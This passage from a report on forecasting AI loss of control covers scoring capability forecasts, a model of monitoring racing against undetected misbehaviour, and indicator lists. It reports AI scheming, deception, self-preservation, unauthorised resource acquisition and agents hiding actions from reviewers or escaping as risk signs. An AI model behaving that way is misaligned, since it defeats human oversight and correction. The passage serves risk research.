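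The early end of the forecast matters most in this calculation, but it also has the weakest inputs. Most of the 9% chance of danger within a year comes from the fast pace. If the probability of the fast pace were 35% instead of 25%, and that of the trend pace were 10 points lower, the chance of danger within a year would rise to 12%.

### How to score the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can average them over several dates. The table scores the three forecasts above at months 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36, for two possible dates on which the danger arrives.

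| Forecast | Danger arrives in month 20 | Danger arrives in month 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.198 | 0.382 |
| Judgement pathway | 0.155 | 0.095 |
| Either pathway | 0.083 | 0.099 |

The forecast based on software alone scores worst in both cases. The other two score about the same if the danger arrives in month 28, and the one that omits a real pathway does slightly better. A forecast can score well on a single outcome for the wrong reason, so scores become useful only after many forecasts.

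The joint forecast is hard to score because there may never be many outcomes, and the danger can arrive unnoticed if safeguards stop an agent that was capable of escaping. It is better to score the forecast for each capability. The software and cyber dates in the example would probably resolve within two years if the forecaster names the tests in advance. A forecaster can also publish conditional forecasts, such as the new probability for judgement if software crosses its threshold by month 8, and score them when the condition is met.

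### Modelling the path to loss of control directly

A joint forecast stops when AI systems become capable of the harm. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has published a model of what could happen to human control as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. It divides that work into a cooperative pool, which helps to keep future systems under oversight, and an uncooperative pool, which makes them harder to oversee. Each pool reproduces itself, and some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, a process the model calls leakage. Monitoring and correction push the other way. The share of uncooperative behaviour they cover is

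O = m / (m + e)

where m is the accumulated stock of methods for catching and fixing misbehaviour, and e is the accumulated stock of ways in which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%, well above the group's somewhat arbitrary 10% threshold for high risk. The share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour. Only 35% of the simulated futures end well. Observed misbehaviour gives some warning. If it is no higher than today's level when AI labour matches human labour, the chance of a good outcome rises to 60%, and if it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. However, for every good path in the simulation there is a bad one with almost the same record of observed misbehaviour.

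The model covers things a joint forecast leaves out, above all the race between monitoring and evasion. It measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than by the calendar, so its dates depend on an assumed pace, as the joint forecast's do. It is also very sensitive to inputs that nobody has measured well. EleutherAI calibrated it as if all misbehaviour reproduced itself, which the group says is not true today. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5% instead of 25%. The model's author puts little weight on its outputs as predictions and sees more promise in using such a model to keep AI development in a range where monitoring still works.

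A joint forecast needs thresholds that can be dated, so it does not suit a gradual loss of control with no clear moment of failure. EleutherAI's model does describe such a loss, since its failures are usually smooth and no single handover of work to AI decides the outcome. It is not meant to cover the slower erosion of control that incentives could cause even if AI systems did what their designers intended. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers safety engineering methods for gradual loss of control, including one that traces how a hazard can build up through ordinary variations in daily work.

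### Indicator lists

Intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack instead of trying to forecast its date. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applies this method to AI. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and drift in a model's behaviour. It also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. Two or more indicators in the same system point to level 3, and three or more in a single case point to level 4.

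The levels are based on the same idea as a required set, that several signs in one system are worse than the same signs spread across different systems. But most of the indicators are tendencies, and none measures software skill, so a model could show several of them and still be unable to do lasting harm. The list has no growth rates, so it gives no dates. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no formal position on today's level.

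Indicators can still improve a joint forecast. A documented case of an agent hiding its actions from a trained reviewer is evidence about the crossing date for deception, which has no trend of its own. Waiting for a high warning level is riskier. The institute's team warn that the systems may already be in use at scale by level 4, too late to start a safeguard that takes nine months to build.
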